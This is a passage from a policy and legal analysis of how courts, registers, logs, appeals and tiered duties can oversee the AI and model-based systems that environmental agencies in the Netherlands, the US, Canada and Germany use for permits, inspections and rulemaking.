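The Council of State reasoned that partly automated decisions could become a "black box" for objectors and leave them at a disadvantage in court. It therefore required the responsible ministers to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, in time, in an accessible form and without waiting to be asked. People must be able to assess this material, or have an expert assess it, and dispute it with reasons. The court also needs it to judge whether the decision is lawful. According to *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019), the Council of State had applied a similar test in two earlier rulings.

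Each part of the duty to disclose addresses a different problem. If a ministry publishes a full dataset after the deadline for appeals, people can't use it to appeal. If it publishes only on request, it helps only the people who already know what to ask for. And a volunteer group may have no use for a million rows of data without an explanation, even if the data are complete and were published on time without a request.

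The ruling didn't stop the programme. The Council of State ordered the ministers to repair the gaps, which it thought they could probably do, and sent separate questions about EU nature law to the Court of Justice. The programme failed on those questions. In May 2019 the Council of State held that the programme couldn't support permits because it relied on the future benefits of conservation measures before they were certain.

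Later Dutch rulings limited the duty and also extended it to other fields. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, describes a second AERIUS ruling from July 2018, which separates data specific to one decision from standard data the software uses for every case. For a farm permit, the specific data would include the number of animals, and the standard data would include national figures for emissions per animal. The agency must make clear which choices it made about the specific data. It has to provide standard data only if it hasn't already done so and a party needs them for an appeal, and that party should specify as far as possible which data it needs.

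This is a workable compromise for an agency that handles thousands of permits, but it puts more work on objectors. The weakest numbers in the first AERIUS case were standard ones, such as the share of farms expected to close, and an objector who doesn't know that such a number exists can't ask for it.

In August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court added that case documents include relevant electronic data. An authority must submit these documents to the other party and the court unless there are compelling reasons for secrecy. In 2020 a civil court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a system that predicted who might commit welfare fraud. The court based its decision on the right to respect for private life, because the government disclosed too little about the risk model and had no safeguards to compensate. The survey also reports that the Council of State hinted that an agency without an impact assessment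 could find it harder to defend an automated decision in court.

For a model that learns from data, the same duty would also cover choices that AERIUS didn't involve. For the Wisconsin manure detector, these include who labelled the training images and why the cut-off was 0.5. Publishing the network's millions of internal weights would add little, since an objector can't make sense of them.

### How US courts review an agency's model

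US courts reach a similar result under different rules. They normally judge an agency's decision on the administrative record (the documents on which the agency based it) and the reasons the agency gave at the time, so the agency can't defend a weak decision with a better explanation written for the lawsuit. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions, including those in which the agency failed to connect the facts to its choice.

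Courts ask whether a model has a rational relationship to the reality it is supposed to represent. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the model was a laboratory test that predicts how much of a pollutant will seep out of buried waste. EPA used it to set limits for treated spent potliner, a hazardous waste from aluminium smelters. The test imitates acidic conditions in an ordinary landfill, but the treated waste went to a dedicated site where conditions were strongly alkaline. Liquid from that site contained much more arsenic and fluoride than the test had predicted. EPA knew this and kept the rule, so the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to EPA rules, struck down the treatment standard.

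The same court had rejected another EPA model in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994). EPA had used a general model of how gases spread to assess an industrial chemical that is not a gas at ordinary temperatures. In both cases, the model might have been suitable for other uses.

A model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail. In *Eagle-Picher Industries v. EPA* (1985), the court upheld a formula that EPA used to score contaminated sites from 0 to 100 and decide which to put on its national list for further investigation and possible clean-up. EPA had set the cut-off at 28.5 to produce the list of at least 400 sites that Congress wanted, so a lower score didn't mean a site was safe. The court accepted the formula as a rough way to sort sites. An inspection ranking would have a similar defence, provided that nobody used the score as proof of a violation.

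The case closest to AERIUS, *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), shows that a successful challenge to a model can leave the rule unchanged. EPA had used a model to predict how much fuel power stations would burn in 2007, and set states' emission budgets accordingly. In some states, power stations were already burning more than the model predicted for 2007. The court sent the rule back for a better explanation. EPA kept its predictions and explained them more fully, and the court accepted them in 2004.

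At a July 2026 panel, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade-union body, argued that black-box machine learning systems could be a problem for courts because no one may know which steps led to an outcome (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, but the cases above require an agency to explain the model's assumptions and method and to respond when evidence contradicts the results, not to trace every internal step. An agency could do much of that for a random forest by showing how the model's predictions compared with inspection results. It would be harder for a language model that summarised 50,000 comments, unless someone had checked a sample against the original comments.

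### When must a US agency disclose the model?

For decades, courts have required agencies to disclose important technical data. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the appeals court in Washington held that an agency can't base a rule on data that is, to a critical degree, "known only to the agency". For many air-pollution rules, the Clean Air Act also requires EPA to publish the factual data behind a proposal and the methods used to obtain and analyse it.

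In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but left deference on facts and policy in place. If a language model helped EPA interpret a statute, a court would now decide for itself what the statute means. The decision is sometimes mentioned in discussions of AI and rulemaking, but it didn't create a duty to disclose AI.

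The duty from *Portland Cement* isn't secure either. In 2008 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that it had no basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Clean Air Act's requirement is safer because it is in the statute. That requirement could arguably apply to the EPA tool that ranks scientific papers for reviews of air-quality standards, since the ranking is part of how staff obtain the evidence. No court appears to have decided this.

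Internal drafts are a harder case. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the same appeals court held that agencies don't have to include privileged internal deliberations in the record. A model's prediction belongs in the record if it is part of the evidence for a rule. But an agency could argue that an AI summary of comments is like a junior employee's memo to a manager. That argument is weaker if nobody has read the comments, because the agency then considered them only through the summary.

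### Warnings about AI-assisted rules, and one ruling

The former federal officials' warning about AI-assisted rules, mentioned earlier, appeared in an August 2026 Bloomberg report. According to the excerpt published by SEJ, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether a comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Classifying a comment as "opposed" has limited legal use because an agency has to answer arguments rather than count votes. One letter showing that a pollution model used the wrong wind data may matter more than 10,000 letters of support.

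At the July panel, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights raised a more serious possibility, that officials could tell the software to ignore comments that mention race or unequal effects. Any such instruction would be in the prompt, so a court that saw only the finished summary would see no sign of it.

People have made mistakes in this work too. Agencies have long hired contractors to read and summarise comments, and a contributor to Notice & Comment argues that AI changes the scale and speed of this delegation. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* points out that an agency usually can't revise its reasoning after it publishes a final rule, and suggests that a court could reject a rule full of AI errors even if each one is minor. That probably overstates the risk from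 minor errors, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm. The risk would be greater if an invented study supported the rule's main finding.

The clearest ruling so far comes from outside environmental law and concerns cancelled grants rather than a regulation. In May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled against the cancellation of roughly $100 million in humanities grants. Staff from DOGE, the cost-cutting office, had asked ChatGPT to say in fewer than 120 characters whether each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to the Miami Herald, the judge criticised the prompts as ill-defined and lacking context. SDNY Blog reports that she found DOGE had relied heavily on ChatGPT for its reasons and had held "decisive authority" over the selection of grants.

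The judge held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to carry them out, CBS News reports. The use of AI wasn't the legal ground for the decision, and the terminations would presumably still have been unlawful if staff had picked the same grants by hand for the same reasons. But the case shows how prompts can become evidence. No court appears to have overturned an environmental rule because an agency used AI, so the warnings are still predictions.

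Such a case is difficult to bring without knowing that an agency used AI. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require an agency to disclose this in a rule. In November 2025, lawyers said in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025) that it had been hard to find out how, when and why environmental agencies were using these tools.

### EPA's refusal to release its impact assessments

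On 5 March 2026, the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and the Free Information Group filed a Freedom of Information Act request with EPA for records about AI and chemical assessments, including screening tools used for seven chemicals. According to PEER, EPA found only its public inventory of AI uses and its final impact assessments for high-impact tools, and it withheld the assessments. EPA said it had no records in 13 other categories, including general rules on AI. That is surprising because EPA has published an AI strategy and a compliance plan, although its answer depends on the exact wording of the request.

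EPA relied on the deliberative-process privilege, which protects internal advice given before a decision so that staff can speak frankly. Its argument is plausible because an agency must complete the assessment before it deploys a tool, and the official who accepts the risk uses the assessment to decide. A reviewer might hesitate to write "this model misses small polluters" if a company's lawyers could read it the next month.

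The groups announced on 15 September that they had appealed to EPA. PEER's director, Tim Whitehouse, argues that the public has a right to know the impact of tools that it pays for and that affect its health, safety and rights. The groups also cite the federal requirement to complete an assessment before deployment.

The groups have other legal arguments. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether an agency treated a document as its final view, and allowed the government to withhold draft opinions about an EPA rule. EPA calls the documents in this dispute final. A document can also lose the privilege if an official adopts it as the reason for a decision, which might apply once someone has signed the assessment and accepted the risk. Even where the privilege applies, the agency generally has to release any facts it can separate from the advice,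 and it can withhold the rest only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would cause harm.

EPA therefore has a stronger case for withholding a reviewer's comments and earlier drafts than for withholding test results, data sources and the safeguards it finally chose. Canadian departments already publish the final results of their assessments, which suggests that publication doesn't make such reviews impossible. EPA might have another reason to withhold some details of an enforcement tool, since the act protects investigative techniques if disclosure would help people evade the law.

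An agency normally has 20 working days to decide an appeal, after which the requester can go to court. No outcome appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### What the Aarhus Convention adds

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 is a treaty on access to environmental information, public participation and access to justice. The EU and the Netherlands are parties, but the United States and Canada aren't. The treaty lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority must answer within a month, or within two months if the request is large or complex.

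The treaty's broad definition of environmental information covers the state of air, water, land and nature, factors such as emissions, and official measures likely to affect them. A flood map or an estimate of a factory's emissions would clearly qualify. An inspection score probably would too if it helps determine which sites the agency controls, but the treaty was written before such systems were common and doesn't mention models or code.

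An authority can withhold information to protect internal communications, trade secrets or intellectual property, among other reasons, but it has to interpret these exceptions narrowly and consider the public interest. Under the EU directive that implements this part of the treaty, authorities can't use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions into the environment. In *Bayer CropScience* (2016), a case that began with a Dutch bee-protection foundation's request for pesticide data, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes information people need to check whether the official assessment of those emissions was correct.

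If a vendor's model estimated a factory's emissions for a permit, objectors could use that ruling to ask for the input data and the method. They would have a weaker claim to the code of a tool that only ranks factories by how likely they are to commit a violation. The treaty also requires that people be able to challenge a refusal before a court or another independent body. A dispute like the one over EPA's assessments would still involve the exception for internal communications, but the authority would have to weigh secrecy against the public interest.

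### Public registers and notice

People can't ask for a model's data if they don't know the model exists. The Dutch government has an online Algorithm Register, which shows a system's risk category and whether it has had an impact assessment. Registration was still voluntary as of January 2026. Verboeket and van den Brink cite Netherlands Court of Audit research that found a significant number of the government's AI systems weren't in the register. The US inventory is compulsory for federal agencies but, as described earlier, omits how often staff depart from a system's output.

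The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has suggested that agencies might prioritise transparency to make their AI systems more legitimate and easier to review, according to Public Citizen. To be useful to someone with a complaint, a register entry for an environmental system should contain:

- the official decisions that use the output, and whether a person decides each case;
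- the office responsible, the supplier and the dates of each version;
- what the system predicts, the main data sources and any cut-off;
- results from testing in real use, including errors and missed cases;
- how often staff depart from the output, and how the agency checks their reviews;
- the impact assessment, with reasons for anything withheld;
- laws, contracts and other bodies that rely on the output;
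- how to correct data or challenge a result.

Publishing all this about an inspection model could help companies avoid inspections. If the model relied on the waste shipments that factories report, a factory might underreport them. The agency could withhold the weights and upcoming target lists while publishing error rates and data sources. It could also release rankings after a year or two. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a permit calculator like AERIUS, because an applicant who cuts emissions to get a better result has done what the rule intends.

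A register informs the general public, while notice tells a particular person that a system played a part in their case. The 2023 text of Canada's directive requires plain-language notice before decisions at impact levels II to IV, and a meaningful explanation when the decision goes against a client. The US Office of Management and Budget's minimum practices for high-impact AI include human review and appeals "when appropriate", but no separate duty to tell people that an agency used AI. The EU's AI Act will require notice to individuals when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and gives a right to an explanation of some harmful decisions. But most environmental uses aren't on the list, and the right to an explanation excludes the Act's critical-infrastructure category, which includes water supply.

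EU data-protection law sets a useful standard for explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions must receive an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough.

When an agency writes to a farm that a manure detector has flagged, a useful notice would include the dated image with the field marked. It would explain that the detector's score measures resemblance to earlier examples and doesn't establish a violation. It would also name the official handling the case and explain how to send evidence, such as a record that the spreading took place on a legal date. The agency can give notice after an inspection if the inspection has to be a surprise. For a permit, both the applicant and the neighbours need notice early enough to comment.

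### A log that can reconstruct one decision

A court reviews a decision as of the time the agency made it. Jurgen Goossens, an administrative law scholar interviewed for Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government* in 2020, says the court must therefore know exactly what the decision rule was then and which data the system used. A model the agency has since retrained may give a different answer.

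The table lists the fields that an agency would need, with entries for an imaginary factory that an inspector decided not to visit.

| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Case and date | Factory 318, inspection list for May, decided 4 May | Finding the decision |
| Official and authority | Regional inspector, with power to add or remove sites | Knowing who could have decided otherwise |
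| System and settings | Version 2.3, trained in January, cut-off of 70 | Running the same model again |
| Inputs, with sources and dates | 900 kilograms of waste shipped last year, from the company's report; last inspected in 2021 | Finding wrong or old data |
| Full output | Score of 64, rank 212 of 500, with a warning about missing data | Seeing what the model produced |
| What the official saw | Score and rank, but not the warning | Judging whether the review was informed |
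| Other evidence | Neighbour's complaint about a smell, 12 April | Checking what the official considered |
| Time and files opened | 40 seconds; complaint not opened | Judging whether the official examined the evidence |
| Decision and reasons | No visit; low score | Comparing the reasons with the evidence |
| Action and notice | None | Working out deadlines and who knew |
| Later corrections | Shipment corrected to 9,000 kilograms on 2 June; new score of 83 | Finding decisions that need another look |

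An investigator who saw only the score and the final decision would conclude that the inspector had sensibly skipped a factory that scored below the cut-off. The other fields show a reporting error, a hidden warning and an unread complaint.

For generated text, the agency also needs to log the prompt, the source passages the system retrieved, the original draft and the official's edits. It has to store the original draft because a vendor may withdraw the model, and the same prompt may produce different text next time.

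Storing logs is a minor challenge for most scores, although Goossens regards storage as a big one, particularly for systems that keep learning. If an agency ranks 5,000 sites every month and each record takes 10 kilobytes, a year of logs takes 600 megabytes, plus copies of each model version. Satellite images or an AI agent's full working files would take far more.

An agency should keep the log at least until the last possible appeal is over, and for permits it would make sense to keep it for as long as the permit is in force. The EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, but an appeal can take longer. In the AERIUS case, the province granted the permits on 14 December 2015, and the Council of State ruled on the missing data 17 months later. The agency can test its logs by having someone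 from another team try to reproduce a few old decisions every year.

### An appeal to someone who can change the result

Court is slow and expensive, so the first challenge usually goes to the agency. For many Dutch decisions, a person has six weeks to object, and the authority must then reconsider the whole decision, not just check it for legal errors. Goossens and his colleague Jurgen de Poorter argue that people should have a right to human intervention at this stage, with someone able to justify how the decision was made.

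A person challenging a decision needs access to an official who can change it, not just someone who can explain the score. Suppose a model puts a house in a high-risk flood zone because its map shows the old ground level, and the owner sends a survey showing that the ground is now a metre higher. If a helpdesk employee can only confirm that the model used the map correctly, the restriction stays. An appeal is useful only if the official can accept the survey, change the zone and have the data corrected so that the next run doesn't repeat the mistake. The official should not have been involved in the first decision, and needs the power to suspend it if it takes effect immediately.

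Individual appeals can't repair a fault that affects many people. If a model wrongly flags 200 farms, 20 appeal and 16 win, 184 farms remain wrongly flagged. The official who hears the appeals therefore needs a way to have the agency search its logs for similar cases. A low number of appeals doesn't show that the model works well, since many people won't know they can appeal or will decide it isn't worth the effort.

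In the Netherlands, administrative courts hear challenges to individual decisions, such as a permit, and can examine the underlying rules indirectly. The choice to use an algorithm isn't legally a "decision", so a group that wants to stop its use altogether has to go to a civil court, as the opponents of SyRI did. Interest groups can challenge individual decisions in the administrative courts if both their articles of association and their actual activities serve the interest at stake. This allowed a group of volunteers who cut birch trees and dam ditches to challenge a national nitrogen model.

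### Who can appeal when nobody inspects?

The neighbour who reported the smell has reason to complain about a missed inspection of Factory 318, unlike the factory's owner. But the agency has sent the neighbour no decision, and the neighbour may not know that a ranking exists.

In the US, a court is unlikely to help directly. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they can't review an agency's choice not to enforce, unless the law limits that choice. A resident has a better chance if a statute requires inspections. Federal law requires inspections of hazardous-waste treatment and disposal facilities at least every two years, but inspecting 20% of large waste generators each year is only a goal in EPA's plan. Under laws such as the Clean Water Act, residents can also sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, but they then have to prove the violation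 without the help of an inspection.

Residents have more options elsewhere. In the Netherlands, people whose interests are affected by a possible violation can ask the authority to enforce the rules. A refusal counts as a decision, so they can object to it and then go to court. If the regional service at IJmuiden ever used a system like the coke-plant prototype and refused a request because a report was "Inconclusive", residents could rely on the AERIUS rulings to ask for the data and assumptions behind that result. In Canada, any adult resident can apply for an investigation of an alleged offence under the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, and the minister must acknowledge the application and investigate as far as the minister considers necessary. The Aarhus Convention requires its parties to let members of the public who meet national criteria challenge an authority's failure to act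 if that failure breaks environmental law. But skipping a low-ranked site isn't necessarily unlawful, so this right helps mainly where the law requires the agency to act.

All of these routes start with someone who suspects a problem. An agency can make problems easier to spot and report by publishing the date of each site's last inspection, as EPA already does for many facilities in an online database, and by letting residents ask for a check. The official who answers should read the complaint and the site's file before seeing the score. In the imaginary case, the official would then have opened the message of 12 April.

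## What duties should each tier carry?

An agency with 50 AI systems can't give every one a full assessment, a blind check of past cases and an outside audit, so it has to decide which systems get the heavier duties. It could base that decision on how much authority the output carries, how much the decision affects people, a score that adds up many factors, or the technology inside the system. These criteria often put the same system in different tiers.

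### Four ways to scale duties

In *Governing Environmental Decisions in the Age of AI*, Ali and Tintawi propose duties that grow as the official's part in the decision shrinks and the official has less chance of catching a mistake. *FAccT-Check on AI regulation* (Simbeck, 2022) describes a similar approach in a law that the German state of Schleswig-Holstein adopted in March 2022. A ministry responsible for both the environment and digitalisation drafted it. Public bodies must assign each system to one of three levels. Level 1 systems propose information or decisions, level 2 systems continuously carry out well-defined tasks, and level 3 systems make decisions even in unforeseen situations. People affected by a level 2 or 3 system have a special right to have the decision reviewed.

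This principle works badly for informational tools whose answers people act on. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of MyCity, a New York City chatbot that wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. No official decision depended on its answers. A chatbot that explained manure rules to farmers would also be in the lowest tier, but a farmer who followed a wrong answer could be fined.

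The US approach puts more weight on effects, although the output must also be a principal basis for the decision. This lets agencies spend their effort where mistakes do harm. Simbeck mentions software that reorders hospital supplies when stocks run low. It acts without a person deciding, but it hardly needs an appeals procedure. The approach is weaker when many small effects add up. Suppose a program approves groundwater withdrawals of 10 cubic metres a day each, and an agency judges each approval to be insignificant. After 2,000 approvals, they would total about 230 litres a second, which could dry up a small stream.

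Canada's score covers many factors, and departments that answer the questions the same way get the same level. But severe harm alone can't raise a system to level III. A small model that uses only a department's own data to advise on storing a persistent poison above an aquifer could easily end up at level II.

Rystrøm and colleagues describe five technical types that could form the basis for a scale of duties, though they don't propose one. They point out that a predictive policing model and a hospital triage assistant can share a risk tier but differ in how they become biased and how well anyone can explain them. An agency can explain a regression by showing its coefficients, but it can't rely on a language model's explanation of itself, which may not match how the model reached its answer. However, a scale based only on technology would assign light duties to AERIUS, the Dutch nitrogen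 calculator, because it used fixed equations, even though it settled thousands of notifications without an official deciding each case.

The principles work best in combination. Authority can determine which duties apply, effects can determine how thorough they are, and the technology can determine how to test the system. Serious effects should also be able to move a system to a higher tier, so the farmers' chatbot would get proper testing despite its initially low tier. A score like Canada's is useful as a minimum.

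### The duties, tier by tier

In the table, R marks a duty that an existing rule imposes on at least some systems in the tier, P marks a proposal by Ali and Tintawi, and I marks an inference from how agencies use these systems. "S-H" stands for Schleswig-Holstein. Apart from the inventory, the US rules cover only high-impact federal AI. Canada's rules cover federal decisions about clients. The table leaves out the EU's AI Act because it lists few environmental uses.

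| Duty | Informational | Decision support | Decision-triggering | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | R (US): inventory; P: public register | Same | Same; I: add the threshold | Same; I: add the legal basis |
| Assessment | I: short note on why no decision depends on it | R (US, Canada); P: for every system | R (US, Canada); P: for every system | R (US, Canada); P: for every system |
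| Testing | I: compare a sample with field observations | R (US, Canada); I: test staff and model together | R (US, Canada); I: validate the threshold | R (US, Canada); I: compare with officials' error rate |
| Human review | I: none for each output | R (Canada, levels III–IV): a person decides; I: measure reliance | R (US): suitable oversight; I: prompt review after the action | R (Canada): tier not allowed at levels III–IV; I: review a sample |
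| Logging | I: keep dated versions | P: enough to reconstruct each decision | P: same; I: time and cause of each action | P: same; I: reasons for each decision |
| Notice | I: state the limits on the output | R (Canada, levels II–IV; S-H); P | R (Canada, levels II–IV; S-H); P | R (Canada, level II; S-H); P |
| Appeal | I: a way to report errors | R (US): when appropriate; P: to an official who can change the result | R (US, S-H); P | R (US, S-H); P |
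| Audit | I: check the classification | I: check a sample of cases | P: independent audit and incident reports | P: independent audit and incident reports |
| Renewal | I: yearly check that no decision depends on it | R (US, Canada); P: more often for critical decisions | Same; I: when the action or threshold changes | Same; I: when the law changes |

In the delegated-authority column, Canada's notice duty applies only at level II, because a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

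The US and Canadian rules set much the same requirements before use, whether a system advises an official or acts by itself. Most of the entries that separate those two tiers are inferences rather than stated requirements, so an agency that only followed the rules could move from an advisory system to one that acts by itself without taking on a new duty.

### The flood model again

The coastal flood model needs little oversight while it only produces a map. The agency lists it in the register, compares it with a sample of surveyed zones, and prints its date and known limits on the map. Once a year, someone asks whether staff have started using it to choose sites.

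When staff receive a ranked list, the agency needs a full assessment, including which communities the ranking moves down. It also needs to record where inspectors would have gone without the list and log what staff saw and chose. Ali and Tintawi would let affected municipalities request a review of their classification and would have the agency specify who can override it.

Once the ranking fills the schedule automatically, the agency also needs legal authority to schedule this way, evidence for the cut-off, a way to stop the system, and an official who checks each schedule soon after it takes effect. A municipality's request for review also becomes more urgent, because if the model has failed to flag a weak sea wall, the agency has to reply before the storm season.

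### Decision support: the official must be able to say no

A simple way to tell decision support from a trigger is to check whether the case waits if the official does nothing. If the action goes ahead instead, the system has triggered it, even if the official could have stopped it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) draws a similar line between systems whose outputs people can override and systems that need human judgment before certain actions.

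Requiring approval isn't enough if officials approve everything, so in this tier the agency must also measure how much officials rely on the tool, using the blind samples and comparisons described earlier. The other tiers don't carry this duty because an informational tool has no particular decision to compare, and with a trigger the agency already knows that the output determines the action.

Officials also need to be able to depart from the output in practice. Schleswig-Holstein's law requires that public servants be able to change decisions that a system prepares or makes. But Simbeck reports that trade unions expected AI to put employees under pressure to accept its proposals unchanged, and wanted the employer to take responsibility for the resulting decisions. Being able to change a decision won't relieve that pressure if a manager counts every departure as a delay. An agency should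 leave departures out of staff performance targets and give officials enough time and information to justify them.

### When the system acts first

Germany limits by statute which agency decisions can be fully automated. An administrative act is a decision that settles an individual case with direct legal effect outside the agency. Under section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, as published in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, such an act can be fully automated only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

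A charge calculated from a metered discharge and a fixed rate could qualify if a law allowed it. A typical permit to take water from a river would not, because German water law gives the authority discretion over whether to grant it. This limit is sensible because a program can't take responsibility for deciding whether a farm or a wetland gets the water.

Section 35a mainly covers delegated authority, however. A flood alert or an internal inspection schedule probably isn't an administrative act, so the section doesn't apply to many triggers. By contrast, Simbeck reads Schleswig-Holstein's law as allowing AI only where there is no room for discretion or judgment. That could exclude even an advisory score for a water permit, which seems too strict if the official really can ignore the score.

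**Choosing the threshold.** A trigger turns a score into an action, so the agency has to justify the point at which it does so. Let *p* be the probability that a zone has a serious defect, *C* the cost of acting when there is none, and *L* the loss from failing to act when there is one. Acting is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a wasted inspection does 1 unit of harm and a missed defect does 9, the agency should inspect whenever the probability of a defect is above 10%. If it then uses the same model to close campsites automatically, and a needless closure does 6 units of harm, the threshold for closure is 40%. The agency should inspect a zone with a 20% probability but not close it, so it can't reuse the inspection threshold for closures.

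It also can't assume that a score of 10 means a 10% probability, so it has to inspect some zones just above and below the cut-off. Even then, finding 10 defects in 100 inspections would only show that the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%.

A software update can change the effect of a cut-off even if the number stays the same. If retraining raises most scores by five points, a cut-off of 70 catches more zones than before. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for this problem, which would specify when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies and therefore needs a new procedure.

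**Stopping it.** The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs poorly. Schleswig-Holstein's law requires public bodies to make sure they notice a failure, can halt the system and can have civil servants take over. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a slide deck from a German e-government network, lists when people must take over under that law: special circumstances in a case, a reported technical problem, technical impossibility, and results that defeat the system's purpose even though it is working correctly. The last is the easiest to miss, because a schedule that sends every inspector to one estuary may still be following its instructions.

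Stopping a system can also cause harm. An agency can usually stop sending penalty letters safely when the program that sends them has a fault, but stopping flood warnings could be more dangerous than sending incorrect ones, so staff need another way to warn people and need to practise using it.

Prompt review limits how long mistakes last. Suppose a system sends 40 automatic orders a day and 10% are wrong. If officials take five days to find and cancel each wrong order, about 20 will be in force at any time. If they take one day, about four will be. Where even one day of error could do irreversible damage, an official should decide before the system sends an order.

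### What delay costs

Some of these duties will delay useful tools. Coglianese (2020), in *Deploying Machine Learning for a Sustainable Future*, made an early case that environmental agencies need machine learning. Coglianese expected agencies to face more problems without much more money, including new chemicals, small methane leaks and factories scattered by 3-D printing. Businesses and the public would also expect more precise and flexible rules. Coglianese cited an estimate that using predictions to screen chemicals could save nearly $1 million for each toxic chemical identified, and Stanford research suggesting that inspection targeting under the Clean Water Act could become up to 600% more efficient.

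The 600% figure is a projection, far above the gain in the hazardous-waste field test. But even at that test's preliminary hit rates, an agency making 100 inspections a month would find 18 fewer severe violators for every month it waited.

Coglianese's examples support different conclusions. Choosing which chemicals to study and which plants to visit is decision support. Coglianese also anticipates fully automated compliance monitoring and, in the longer term, a type of automated regulation based on performance. Those systems could belong to the upper tiers, and better inspection targeting is little evidence that they would be safe. Coglianese names four obstacles: outdated computer systems, a shortage of skilled staff, vague objectives, and concerns about privacy, fairness and transparency. An agency has to clarify its objectives anyway to justify a threshold.

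Caputo also warns that procedures can pile up. The recent US revision of the standard for fine particles in air changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and had a 200-page preamble. Caputo argues that evaluating a system once and reusing the results across many decisions would let oversight costs grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The Office of Management and Budget similarly encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

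Letting agencies complete some duties after deployment can reduce the delay further. Because an inspector still chooses each visit, an agency could start using an inspection ranking after a short test and measure how much inspectors rely on it during the first months. A system that closes campsites needs the evidence before deployment. US high-impact systems would still face the delay, because they need an impact assessment before deployment even when they only advise.

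### Can a small agency do this?

A local water authority with three technical staff can't run the same programme as EPA. For its simplest tools, the baseline could be a record of what each tool does, who is responsible for it, which decisions use its output, what happens if nobody responds, and how to report an error. This would take perhaps an hour per tool, and trivial software could be exempt. Simbeck warns that documenting every system could become bureaucratic and suggests applying transparency duties only under certain conditions, such as when a system helps prepare administrative acts.

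Small agencies can also share tests, and the Office of Management and Budget already tells federal agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. But a shared test can't show how local staff use a model or whether it suits local conditions. Rystrøm and colleagues blame MyCity's errors partly on insufficient testing for its specific job.

Some local checking takes little staff time. Blindly reviewing 50 cases a year at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, the sample will contain about five errors, which is enough to reveal a very bad model but too few to judge the reviewers. An agency that can't manage this much should keep the tool informational, or join with other agencies before letting it influence decisions. Some agencies will therefore lose benefits that a larger neighbour gets.

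### Will agencies choose the lowest tier?

Every scale gives agencies a reason to choose the label with fewer duties. A classification can also be too broad to be useful. Land Schleswig-Holstein's *Zulässigkeit des Einsatzes von textbasierten Dialogsystemen unter Nutzung maschinellen Lernens* (2023), a proposal to approve ChatGPT for the state administration, put the whole service at level 1. That was reasonable for a chatbot that only answered staff questions, but the same product could later do work that belongs at a higher level. The proposal left the final decision on using ChatGPT to each public body.

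Two presumptions would help classify systems. If an output reaches someone who is making a decision, the agency would have to treat the system as decision support unless it could show that the output made no difference. If an action goes ahead when nobody responds, the agency would have to treat the system as a trigger. Unlike the US list of presumed high-impact uses, these presumptions would apply without a finding that the output was a principal basis for the decision or action.

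An outside body should also check a random sample of the lower classifications. According to figures Caputo cites, US agencies reported 3,611 AI uses and labelled 445 of them high-impact. We can't tell from these counts alone whether the other 3,166 labels are right. If an auditor checked 30 of an agency's lower labels at random, they would almost certainly find a mistake if the agency had misclassified a third of those systems. If they found none, up to about 10% of the labels could still be wrong.

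Schleswig-Holstein's law has levels but no such check, and Simbeck criticises it for not providing a supervisory authority. The Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (2026), a government bill from March, would rename the law and link it to the EU's AI Act, but its amendments to the law don't add such an authority.

Courts could give agencies another reason to be honest. Caputo proposes "deference to audit", under which judges, instead of deferring to an agency's expertise, would check whether it had audited its AI against set standards. This would work only if someone set good standards and courts accepted the idea.

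None of these checks would catch everything. An auditor can't sample a tool that the agency never registered. An agency could also escape the presumption about triggers by adding an approval button that staff press without reviewing the output. That system would formally count as decision support, and only the measurements of reliance would show otherwise.
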